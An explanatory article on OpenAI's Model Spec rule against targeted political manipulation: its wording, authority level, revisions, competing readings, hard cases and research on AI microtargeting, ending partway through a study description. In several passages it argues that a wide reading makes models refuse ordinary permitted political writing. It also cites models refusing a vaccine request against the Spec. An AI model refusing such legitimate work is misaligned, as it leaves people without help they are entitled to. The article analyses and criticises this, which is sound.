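# The OpenAI Model Spec rule against targeted political manipulation

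## What the rule says and how it has changed

The Model Spec is a public document in which OpenAI describes how it intends its AI models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior". One of its many rules allows a model to write political material for a general audience, such as a speech for a candidate or an essay against a tax, but not material meant to manipulate the political views of a named person or a particular group of voters.

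OpenAI has revised the Spec several times, most recently on 29 October 2026. The quotations of the rule below come from the version of 27 October 2025, where it appears under the heading "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views".

Persuasion is any attempt to change what people think or do by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that exploits a person's weaknesses or hides how it works, rather than giving reasons. Scholars disagree about where manipulation begins, and OpenAI does not define the word in the rule. Targeting means writing or choosing a message for a named person or a defined demographic group. Microtargeting is targeting that uses data on several personal attributes, such as age, job and past votes, to fit a message to each recipient.

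The rule's heading refers to political activity that is both targeted and manipulative, though either can occur without the other. A candidate who talks to farmers about farm policy is targeting them, but hardly anyone would call that manipulative. A scare story broadcast to a whole country may well be manipulative, even though it isn't targeted.

### Levels of authority

Every section of the Spec has a level of authority, and so does every message in a conversation with a model. Where two instructions conflict, the one with more authority wins. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has five levels:

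| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec itself, with the detailed policies it contains | Nothing in a conversation, including OpenAI's own system messages |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Root rules; OpenAI's system messages can also change the Spec's system-level rules |
| Developer | Companies and programmers who build on OpenAI's models, plus some defaults in the Spec | Root and system instructions; developers can explicitly change the defaults |
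| User | The person using the product, plus some defaults in the Spec | Any higher level; users and developers can explicitly change the defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Any higher level, even by implication from context |

Below all of these come quoted text, web pages and the output of tools, which have no authority of their own.

The political rule has root authority, so it overrides conflicting developer instructions. For example, a consultancy might build a canvassing app on OpenAI's models and instruct the model to write each voter a message that plays on that voter's known anxieties. Under OpenAI's procedure, the model first collects every instruction from the Spec and the conversation that might bear on its reply, and gives each one the authority level of the section or message it came from. It then discards any instruction that conflicts with the letter or implied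 intent of a higher-level one, or that a later message at the same level has replaced. The consultancy's instruction has only developer authority, so the model discards it. The consultancy's other instructions, such as to write in Spanish and stay under 200 words, still apply.

No customer can therefore get around the rule by paying or arguing, at least on paper. This is unusual within the Spec, because OpenAI prefers to place as many instructions as possible at the guideline level to avoid being paternalistic. It reserves the root level for rules it thinks necessary across the whole range of people who use its models. Political neutrality, by contrast, is only a default, so a user who wants one side of an argument can ask for it.

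This rule's root-level status fits better with the "red-line principles" near the start of the Spec than with OpenAI's general description of root-level instructions. OpenAI describes those instructions as mostly prohibitions on behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe, cause direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the chain of command (its name for the order of authority). A letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities about the mayor does none of these things in any obvious way. The red-line principles are commitments that OpenAI makes for all deployments of its models. One is that humanity should control how people use AI and how AI behaviour is shaped. Under this principle, OpenAI undertakes not to let anyone use its models to exclude or manipulate people, whether by targeting them or at scale, to weaken their autonomy or to reduce their part in civic life. This red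 line is broader than the rule because it covers manipulation at scale as well as targeted manipulation and isn't limited to politics.

### The text of October 2025

The rule prohibits content "specifically designed to manipulate" what particular people or demographic groups think about politics. It applies to advice and instructions too, so it covers campaign strategy as well as finished copy. OpenAI gives three examples of requests that a model should refuse: advice on how to turn Indian voters against the current government, a campaign advert that exploits young Generation Z Americans' fears about the Chinese Communist Party, and a letter to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans.

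Of the three examples, only the advert involves an openly manipulative technique. The letter has a narrow audience, defined by age, race and sex, but the request contains nothing about fear or deceit. The question about Indian voters concerns an entire national electorate, which is about as broad as a "demographic group" can get.

The rule also allows models to produce political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", on any topic and about any politician, party or campaign. The content must not "exploit the unique characteristics of a particular individual or demographic for manipulative purposes". OpenAI's worked examples of permitted content include a persuasive speech for a candidate.

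In commentary addressed to human readers, OpenAI says it wants to foster intellectual freedom in political discourse and protect the integrity of civic conversations. It says that because its models are becoming more persuasive, it is "taking a cautious approach" and restricting help with strategies and messages aimed at specific audiences. It adds that its models still engage with most political content and that it is looking for ways to widen that scope.

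So the justification is precautionary, and OpenAI presents the restriction as something it may loosen. It cites no experiment in support. The commentary also describes a wider restriction than the instruction does. The instruction applies to content designed to manipulate, but the commentary refers to messages "targeted at specific audiences" and doesn't mention manipulation. Someone relying on the commentary will therefore refuse to write the farm-policy leaflet for farmers, even though the instruction may allow it.

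The rule belongs to a group of sections on "restricted content", for which OpenAI allows one exception and rules out any others for informational or historical purposes. A model may transform or analyse text that the user has supplied, such as by translating it, summarising it or correcting its grammar, even if the model would have to refuse to write such a text from scratch. It must not add new disallowed material. OpenAI reasons that a translation adds little danger when the user already has the text, and that other tools could do the job anyway. On this reading, a model can translate or classify a leaked microtargeted advert for a journalist or for the campaign that wrote it, because the exception as worded does not distinguish between them.

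The rule covers the help a model gives to someone who wants to influence other people. Separate principles in the Spec, on objectivity and on not having an agenda, address whether the model itself pushes its user towards a political view.

### Usage Policies and account monitoring

The Spec describes how models should behave. OpenAI's Usage Policies cover what customers may do with its products, and OpenAI monitors accounts to enforce them. If a model writes the letter about the neighbour's insecurities, it has departed from the Spec, and OpenAI's remedy is better training. OpenAI concedes in the Spec that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. If a customer breaks the Usage Policies, OpenAI can act against the customer's account, whether or not the model behaved as intended.

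OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit using its services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities. The specific uses listed under this ban include political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization activities", meaning efforts to discourage people from voting. Microtargeting would often require profiling people, or inferring sensitive attributes about them, from their behaviour or personal traits, and a separate passage on privacy prohibits both.

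OpenAI's flat ban on "political campaigning" does not cover the candidate's speech that the Spec permits, because OpenAI defines the phrase narrowly. *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, an OpenAI help page, defines campaigning as generating or distributing *scaled* messaging that argues for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use the models for internal memos, research and data analysis, and to help with a speech or talking points that a person will deliver. They may not use them to produce campaign emails or texts for distribution, run public-facing chatbots or work out which voter should receive which message. Individualised or segmented messages for distribution are banned even if a human reviews each one before it is sent. These limits apply to all users, not only official campaigns. OpenAI says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments more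 time to adapt to AI.

The Spec's rule depends on a message's audience and purpose, while the campaigning ban in the Usage Policies depends on scale and distribution. Sending ten thousand identical emails praising a candidate to the general public breaks the Usage Policies but not the Spec's rule. A manipulative letter to one neighbour breaks the Spec's rule but is too small to count as campaigning, though the general ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might still cover it. The campaigning ban covers campaign emails tailored to different groups of voters without anyone having to decide whether they are manipulative, which is the hardest question the Spec's rule raises.

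This division of labour makes some sense because a model usually cannot determine from a single request whether its reply will be read out once at a village hall or be one of thousands in a batch. OpenAI has a better chance of noticing large batches from patterns across an account. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes teams that look for patterns of misuse and investigate covert influence operations, and says the company restricts or terminates access when it finds abuse.

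Under the current Usage Policies, OpenAI may exempt particular partners from certain restrictions case by case, but the October 2025 Spec has no such provision for root-level rules. OpenAI describes those rules there as fixed and applicable to all instances of its models.

The ban on campaigning has been stable. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective 29 October 2025, already had the same words on campaigning, lobbying, election interference and demobilisation. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded the same wording in July 2026. OpenAI's changelog for the November 2026 version listed no change on campaigning, though it did list changes on training other models, children and teenagers, high-stakes uses, national security and services that resell access to its models.

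### From the first draft to the 2026 rewrite

The Spec has changed a good deal more since its first draft, which OpenAI published in May 2024 with *Introducing the Model Spec*. That draft seems to have had no rule against targeted political manipulation. A news report on the draft, thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai model spec behavior rules guidelines artificial intelligence*, lists six rules: follow the chain of command, comply with the law, provide no information hazards, respect creators, protect privacy, and avoid content unsuitable for work. None is about political persuasion. The order of authority was also simpler. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* gives it as platform, developer, user, then tool.

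The rule was in place by 12 February 2025, when OpenAI released a major revision of the Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists it among that version's platform-level rules, under the same heading it had in October. "Platform" was then the name of the top level, so the rule has had the highest authority since at least that date. Although the revision included this firm limit on political targeting, OpenAI promoted it mainly for its permissiveness. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented the revision as a commitment to intellectual freedom "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails kept against real harm.

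Two months later, in April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the procedure it uses to assess whether new models have dangerous capabilities. This made the rule more important, because OpenAI proposed to deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, the limits on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

There is a reasonable case for leaving political persuasion out of the framework. The framework is about severe harm, and the harm from political persuasion depends heavily on who spreads a message and how far, which testing a model before release cannot measure. But OpenAI justifies the rule by the growing persuasiveness of its models, and a rule about requests does not measure that growth. Unless OpenAI tracks it in some regular way, neither the company nor anyone else has a good basis for deciding when to tighten or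 relax the caution. This objection seems strong, though it concerns how OpenAI justifies the rule, not whether the rule itself is sound.

In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a public input exercise that compared people's rankings of model responses with those of a "Model Spec Ranker", a version of GPT-5 Thinking set up to rank responses according to the Spec. OpenAI found that people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated in what OpenAI calls speech boundaries: political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The comparison is indirect, since people were disagreeing with one model's reading of the Spec and not necessarily with the Spec itself. Still, it identified political content as an area where the Spec was either unclear or unpopular.

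According to LLMBase's summary, the public exercise had about 1,000 participants worldwide, and OpenAI responded by clarifying that political content for an unspecified or broad audience is allowed whatever its topic or subject. The October 2025 text includes this permission. The exercise is not known to have led OpenAI to narrow the ban on targeting.

The rewrite of 29 October 2026 is the eighth version of the Spec, according to a Japanese news report that compares it with the 18 August version (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, 2026). OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It removed the main heading "Stay in bounds", which had covered restricted content, and added "Minimize harm". It kept the five levels of authority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*,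 compared the texts and found the red-line principles unchanged, so the commitment against targeted or scaled manipulation is still there.

It is less certain what happened to the political rule itself. The news reports by 日本時事新聞, Newsroom America (*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026) and Constantin (*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026) do not mention it, which is weak evidence that it did not change. The general direction of the rewrite also suggests that the rule survives. Newsroom America reports that minimising harm still includes respect for "firm safety boundaries", and the rule would fit in the new "Minimize harm" part.

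But OpenAI did change levels this time, demoting the principle on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root to user level. It also changed its account of what the root level is for, with less emphasis on physical harm and more, as Mowshowitz notes, on exposing private information and breaking the law. Neither of those obviously describes political manipulation. Anyone applying the rule to a current model should check its 2025 heading, wording and level against the text dated 29 October 2026.

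## Deciding whether a request breaks the rule

OpenAI does not publish a step-by-step test for the rule, but its wording breaks down into four questions:

1. Is the subject political? OpenAI's examples involve a national government, a foreign ruling party, a mayor and abortion bans, so policy issues count as well as elections.
2. Does the user want to change someone's views, or only to inform? Campaign advice counts as an attempt to change views, even if no voter ever reads it.
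3. Is the audience a named person or a defined group?
4. Does the message exploit something particular to that audience?

The rule doesn't cover requests that aren't political or that only seek information. A model may write political persuasion for a general audience unless the text exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. A national television advert could do this through a coded appeal to one minority's fears. A model must refuse to write political persuasion that both targets an audience and exploits its characteristics. Requests for persuasion that targets a defined audience without exploiting its characteristics are difficult to judge.

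*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) includes a grading rubric that helps separate informing from persuading. Graders count advice on which themes would convince young urban voters to back a party as political persuasion, but not neutral help with researching an issue or contacting a representative. The rubric is stricter than OpenAI's rule because graders also count open endorsement of a candidate.

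A request can also mention an audience without asking for a message tailored to it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses a test question about campaign materials for demographic groups that doesn't name any group or its interests. The question was inspired by an OpenAI policy against materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". The paper argues that fairly generic materials written in response might not break the policy, because they would not be tailored enough to anyone.

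The model has to answer all four questions from the conversation alone. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what the user will do with the output. It tells models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. In the Model Spec's section on illicit behaviour, it also tells them never to ask about a user's intent just to decide whether to refuse.

### A narrow and a wide reading

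A request breaks the rule on a narrow reading only if it involves both targeting and exploitation, while on a wide reading targeting is enough. OpenAI does not use these labels or acknowledge that the rule is ambiguous.

The narrow reading fits the main instruction better. OpenAI prohibits content "specifically designed to manipulate" people's views, and it could have written "influence" if it meant to forbid all targeted persuasion. The condition attached to broad content also refers to exploitation "for manipulative purposes". Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI tells models never to refuse a request unless the chain of command requires it, which suggests that the model should comply in doubtful cases. OpenAI's commentary on the rule is broader, but it is not an instruction to the model.

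The wide reading fits OpenAI's examples better, since neither the letter to 32-year-old Black men nor the question about Indian voters involves exploitation. The permission also now depends more on audience. In the earlier wording, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit anyone's characteristics. An honest leaflet for nurses could arguably have qualified. In October 2025 OpenAI limited the permission to content for "an unspecified or broad audience", which excludes the leaflet but doesn't make it forbidden. On the narrow reading, neither the permission nor the prohibition would cover it, and a model should then help.

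OpenAI's response to its 2025 public survey is also evidence against the narrow reading. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, many participants wanted models to produce more tailored political content, and OpenAI declined because of the risks of large-scale individualised targeting. Under the narrow reading, models could already have produced tailored content that exploited nobody, so OpenAI would have had much less to decline. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) also mentions "scaled targeted political persuasion", rather than manipulation, as a social concern behind its policies.

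### OpenAI's four worked examples

The simplest of the four examples in the Spec is a request for a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice in an election. The model should write the speech because it is a general endorsement with no particular target.

Another user wants a letter that exploits the insecurities of a neighbour, John, so that he stops supporting the mayor. The model should decline and offer a persuasive letter that isn't personally targeted. A third user asks for social media posts that stir anti-government feeling among 18- to 25-year-olds in Great Britain by emphasising their economic anxieties. The model should decline and offer posts about personal finance and the UK economy for a broad audience.

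Both requests combine targeting with an appeal to people's worries, so a model should refuse them on either reading. The sample refusals are more informative. In John's case, the model declines to write messaging that targets a specific person "or exploits their insecurities", which suggests that either is enough reason to refuse. In the British case, it declines to write content meant to influence a particular group's political views and doesn't mention the anxieties.

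The remaining example is harder. A 41-year-old man with two young daughters and a strong interest in AI policy is thinking of voting for Candidate X. To stress-test his beliefs, he asks the model to change his view. In OpenAI's preferred answer, the model says it can't engage in tailored political persuasion. It then offers information about AI policy and matters that might interest a parent of young daughters, followed by the general case that supporters of Candidate Y make against X.

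OpenAI marks two other answers as violations. One is a flat refusal, which it considers unhelpful. The other is launching into an argument that Candidate X would be terrible for AI policy. OpenAI reasons that if the model did this, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

The refusal protects other people whose details a user might type in, rather than the father, who has consented and from whom the model hides nothing. This reasoning only works on the wide reading. On the narrow reading, an impostor wouldn't need to pose as a father who cares about AI policy to get an argument on the subject suited to him, because the argument exploits no weakness.

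The protection is also fairly weak. An impostor still receives information chosen to suit the father, along with the general case against Candidate X, and could easily combine them. The impostor could also request a speech on Candidate Y's AI policy without mentioning an audience, and then send it to one man. Users who sincerely want a good argument against their own views get a weaker one. Whether the protection justifies this depends partly on how much more persuasive tailoring makes an argument.

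Mowshowitz also noticed that the approved answer addresses the user as a parent with young daughters, which looks like a demographic group. He thought the answer was fine but seemed to contradict the stated policy. OpenAI may mean that a model can tailor information but not arguments. This distinction is hard to maintain, because choosing which facts to give someone is one of the main ways to persuade them.

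A separate principle in the Spec, "Don't have an agenda", does not explain the refusal either. It forbids a model to steer its user in pursuit of its own agenda, and a model that argues against Candidate X because the user asked it to is following the user's agenda. OpenAI lists several ways a model could steer its user, including psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis, and says that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy. Mowshowitz doubts that the principle will be easy to apply, since almost everyone wants some selection of facts, and asks what an "independent agenda" would be.

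OpenAI also considers that refusing to engage with controversial topics can be a form of steering, so refusing is not automatically safe. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a case, unrelated to targeting, in which OpenAI models refused a request about vaccines. The refusal conflicted with the Spec's principles on presenting any point of view and keeping no topic off limits.

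Overall, the examples favour the wide reading, mainly because of the one about the father. OpenAI therefore probably wants its models to treat targeting alone as enough to break the rule.

### Harder cases

The Spec doesn't include any of the following requests, so the verdicts are inferences from its wording. Each verdict assumes that the message is honest and doesn't exploit anyone's weaknesses.

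| Request | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| A leaflet from a union urging nurses to support a ballot measure on hospital staffing | Write it | Refuse if nurses are a demographic group; offer a leaflet for the general public |
| A translation of a neutral voter guide for a linguistic minority | Translate it | Translate it |
| A daughter's letter to persuade her father to vote yes in a referendum | Write it | Decline to tailor it to him; offer a general letter |
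| A constituent's letter to persuade her legislator to oppose a bill | Write it | Decline to tailor it to the legislator; offer a general letter |

Whether the model may write the leaflet depends on whether nurses are a "demographic group", a term OpenAI doesn't define. Its examples use nationality, generation, age, race and sex, but never occupation. If nurses count, farmers and teachers presumably do too, and the rule would prohibit a good deal of ordinary interest-group politics. A leaflet for the general public would be little use to a union writing to its members. If the union wanted to frighten nurses with baseless talk of losing their licences, the model should refuse whether or not nurses count as a demographic group. Even if the model is right to write an honest leaflet, the union could break OpenAI's separate ban on campaign messaging at scale by printing thousands of copies.

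The voter guide is an easy case because its purpose is to inform. Even if it argued for one side, the Spec's exception for transforming user-supplied text would probably cover translating it, but the exception would not cover writing a new paragraph on why members of this minority should vote no.

Like the letter to John, the daughter's letter is meant to persuade one named man. She might mention her father's forty years on fishing boats and what the referendum would mean for fishing quotas. These details tailor the letter to him, but they also make a letter from a daughter worth reading. If she asked the model to use his guilt about missing her childhood to persuade him, her request would be much closer to the one about John.

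The legislator is a specific individual, and the constituent wants to change her mind. Applied literally, the wide reading prevents a model from helping with the obvious version of the letter, which would mention the legislator's district and voting record. It's hard to believe that OpenAI wants this, since writing to a representative is a basic form of political participation. A workable version of the wide reading would need an exception for such letters. One could argue for an exception because the letter is meant to change a vote and not a political view, or because people who hold public office invite such letters, but OpenAI makes no exception on either ground.

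OpenAI's standard for its own rules is that, given a realistic prompt, one reader should be able to write an answer that another recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule, even if some marginal cases still require judgement. The rule doesn't meet that standard for three of the four requests above, all of which are fairly ordinary.

### What counts as manipulation

On the narrow reading, a model has to decide what is manipulative, and philosophers disagree about this. Writing about online manipulation in 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of how manipulative chatbots change beliefs, cites their work for the idea that manipulation infringes autonomy, "the capacity for self-government".

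Robert Noggle argues in his 1996 article *Manipulative Actions* that a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the manipulator's own ideals for them. Nothing has to be hidden. Frightening a friend about a danger is manipulative if you privately think the danger is trivial, but not if you sincerely think it is serious.

AI research defines manipulation in similarly varied ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats it as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. Rational persuasion, by contrast, succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), manipulation is often covert but need not be, and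 it can exploit emotional weaknesses to bypass careful thought.

These differences matter for OpenAI's example of an advert that plays on young Americans' fears about the Chinese Communist Party. On Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, it matters whether viewers can tell how the advert is influencing them. On Noggle's, it matters whether the advertiser thinks the fears are justified. On the account in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, the advert probably counts as manipulation if the fear replaces careful thought.

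An honest letter to 32-year-old Black men about abortion would not be manipulative on any of these accounts, and neither would a tailored argument for the father who asked for one. So either OpenAI uses "manipulate" unusually broadly, or it forbids some persuasion that isn't manipulative.

### Is targeting the right place for the line?

Targeting is a good practical test because the request often identifies the audience, which the user has to mention to get a tailored result. A model has no way to check whether the user believes the message or whether its readers will understand how it influences them. OpenAI doesn't make this argument for the political rule specifically, but it follows from OpenAI's general point that models have little context.

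Users can try to avoid a refusal by leaving the audience out of the request. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about the Spec's section on illicit behaviour, that refusing a request the model would accept in less suspicious words in effect encourages users to reword it and try again. The same is true here, although a user who conceals the audience also loses some of the tailoring, because getting a message that suits a 32-year-old Black man requires supplying some of the relevant facts.

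Another argument is about autonomy. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that with enough data, algorithms can give individuals or small groups exactly the input likely to influence them. It cites Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum for the view that successfully steering voters may harm their autonomy. This argument is strong against microtargeting with data that people don't know a campaign holds, but much weaker against the daughter, because her father knows exactly who is writing to him and why.

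Targeted messages can also escape public scrutiny. Opponents can answer a speech and journalists can check it, but a private message to a few thousand voters may never reach anyone with a reason to challenge it, and a candidate could make incompatible promises to different groups. OpenAI does not mention this problem in its commentary, though it seems at least as important as the growing persuasiveness of its models. Strictly, however, the objection is to secret delivery rather than targeting, since a targeted message can be public, like a union leaflet on a hospital noticeboard.

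Mowshowitz called targeting "a very strange place to draw the line" in his review of the February 2025 version, but he then softened the criticism, accepting that targeted persuasion carries extra danger, especially microtargeting at scale. A daughter's single letter is very different from that. But a model can't see the scale of use, so a rule aimed at campaigns will also apply to some letters like hers.

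The hard cases above suggest two further objections. First, on the wide reading, the rule covers ordinary canvassing, such as volunteers talking to pensioners about pensions and to students about tuition fees. Second, on either reading, it does not cover most manipulation aimed at everyone, such as a nationwide scare story, although other parts of the Spec or the Usage Policies may still apply. A rule against manipulative political content for any audience would cover the scare story, but a model would then have to judge whether every political request involves manipulation.

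Leaving "manipulate" undefined gives OpenAI flexibility, and no definition would settle every case. OpenAI calls the Spec "inherently underspecified". But OpenAI could remove much of the uncertainty by stating whether the rule allows an honest message for a defined group, which wouldn't require taking a side in the philosophical debate.

### Where the EU and Anthropic draw the line

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025, restricts the personal data that advertisers can use to target political advertising online. They can use only data collected from the person concerned, and only if that person has explicitly and separately consented to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, they may not use profiling based on sensitive categories such as race, political opinions or trade union membership. The regulation also requires labels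 and transparency notices on political adverts, which partly addresses the concern about messages that opponents never see.

Under this approach, the problem would be an advertiser using racial profiling to deliver the letter online, not the writing of a letter to 32-year-old Black men. Consent also matters much more than it does under OpenAI's rule. The father supplies his own details and asks for the argument, which is close to the kind of targeting the EU permits (though a private conversation with a chatbot would not normally be political advertising). OpenAI worries about impostors because a model has only the user's account of who he is, whereas a regulator can examine an advertiser's data and consent records.

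Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to broadly ban campaign and lobbying content. In a usage policy that took effect on 15 September 2025, it narrowed the ban to uses that are deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involve voter and campaign targeting. It said the broad ban had hindered legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. Like OpenAI's Usage Policies, Anthropic's policy sets terms for customers, and later revisions may differ.

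Anthropic's policy lists deception and targeting as separate grounds, so a deceptive scare story for the whole country can break it without any targeting. Whether the union's leaflet breaks it is unclear, because "voter and campaign targeting" could cover any message for a defined group of voters, or only the use of data to decide which voters get which message.

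## Whether tailoring makes a political message more persuasive

A tailored message can persuade people even if the tailoring adds nothing. Suppose a campaign sends retired teachers a message written for them, and their support for a policy rises by 5 points on a 100-point scale. A message written for everyone might have worked just as well. An experimenter can compare a tailored message with no message, with a general message on the same side of the issue, or with a mismatched message written for a different sort of person. The first comparison measures the effect of the whole text. Only the other two measure the targeting advantage, which is the extra attitude change that comes from fitting the message to its reader.

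Comparing tailored messages with mismatched ones can give a different result from comparing them with general ones, because a mismatched message may do worse than a general one. In the charity experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), mismatched appeals consistently did worse than both tailored and general ones, but tailored appeals beat general ones in only one of the two studies. If the studies had compared tailored appeals only with mismatched ones, tailoring would have looked useful in both. The comparison with general messages matters most for OpenAI's rule, because the model should offer a general message when it refuses to write a tailored one.

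### The main GPT-4 experiment

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) made both comparisons. Its 8,587 American participants first reported ten attributes: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. A web application put some of these into a prompt for GPT-4, then the strongest public model, which wrote about 200 words arguing for a position on one of four issues. The researchers told GPT-4 to tailor its arguments, tone and style to these attributes without mentioning them or revealing that it was an AI.

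About 64% of participants received a message tailored to one, three, five, seven or nine of their real attributes. Another 16% received a general message, which GPT-4 wrote without any personal data, and 10% received a message tailored to attributes they did not have. The remaining 10% read nothing. Everyone then answered five questions about the issue. The table shows the effect of each kind of message in percentage points, compared with the group that read nothing.

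| Issue | Tailored | General | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did 1.37 points worse than the general ones, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.226). A rough 95% interval calculated from that P value runs from 3.6 points worse to just under 1 point better, so a large advantage from targeting is hard to reconcile with these data. On China and NATO, the general message did significantly better. On NATO, the tailored message did 4.66 points better than the mismatched one but 2.75 points worse than the general one, which shows how much the result depends on the baseline.

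Using more attributes didn't help either. Each extra one added an estimated 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations for their result. The best arguments on these issues may be the same for nearly everyone, GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or it may have reduced each group to an off-putting stereotype. Better models could fix the last two problems but wouldn't change the first. The researchers tested one model, one way of prompting it and a single short message, and thought their result might be a lower bound on what language models could do with personal data.

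### Results that point the other way

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) matched adverts to openness to experience, a personality trait that involves seeking out novelty and examining oneself. British participants rated ten real Facebook political adverts for persuasiveness and completed a personality questionnaire. The better an advert matched a participant's openness, the more persuasive the participant rated it. Adverts that ChatGPT had rewritten for people high or low in openness showed the same pattern, though the effect was less than half as large. For adverts rewritten by the older GPT-3, the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

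These experiments measured how persuasive people found an advert, not whether it changed their minds, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes. Simchon and colleagues defend their measure with a meta-analysis in which ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. Ratings are therefore informative, but they leave most of the variation in attitudes unexplained. The experiments also compared better-matched adverts with worse-matched ones, without a general advert as a baseline.

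Some of the same researchers later tested whether a warning would help. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people a pop-up when a political advert matched their personality, but the matched adverts were still more persuasive. The advantage doesn't seem to depend entirely on the targeting being secret.

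The best evidence that targeting makes political messages more persuasive comes from an experiment with human-made video adverts, published by Ben Tappin and colleagues in 2023. According to the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, the researchers first showed many adverts to more than 23,000 people and recorded which ones worked on whom. They then used those data to choose adverts for over 5,000 more people. Choosing by a single attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advert. Using more attributes brought no further gain, and the benefit varied a good deal between the two policies tested, an immigration bill and universal basic income.

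Tappin and colleagues measured policy support and used a demanding baseline, so their result can't be dismissed for the same reasons as the personality findings. The difference probably comes from how they tailored the message. GPT-4 had to predict what would appeal to a 60-year-old Republican, while Tappin's team had data on how such people had responded. This matters for the rule because a campaign could ask a model for twenty general adverts without mentioning an audience, test them on voters and send each group the one that worked best. OpenAI's separate ban on using its models to decide which voters get which message would apply only if the campaign also used them for that step.

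The most widely repeated figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 on subjects such as school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of bringing people closer to its side than a human opponent without it.

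That comparison changes both the debater and the data, so it doesn't measure the targeting advantage. The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with and without the data. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as significant (P = 0.04), but in September 2026 they corrected a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (2026) gives a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a 95% interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). The result is therefore compatible with no advantage and also with a very large one. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, still presents the 81.2% figure as the effect of personalisation.

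Researchers also disagree about which attributes a fair test should use. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues matched ChatGPT's messages to traits such as personality and moral values and found effects on attitudes and intentions in marketing, health and politics. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz then argued that the null result with GPT-4 was to be expected because simple demographics reveal little about a person's psychology. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have these data but not personality scores. They agreed that their experiment didn't rule out that personalisation could make AI more persuasive.

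### Evidence from newer models

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) describes two further experiments with GPT-4, on immigration and on politics in school classrooms. General messages, tailored messages and six-turn conversations mostly moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear difference between them. The experiments could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a small advantage from tailoring.

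A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), did find an effect. It had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and later appeared in *Science* (UK AI Security Institute, *How do AI models persuade?*). The researchers personalised the conversations by putting the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, by training models on conversations accompanied by personal data, or by using a second model that drew on such data to choose the most persuasive reply.

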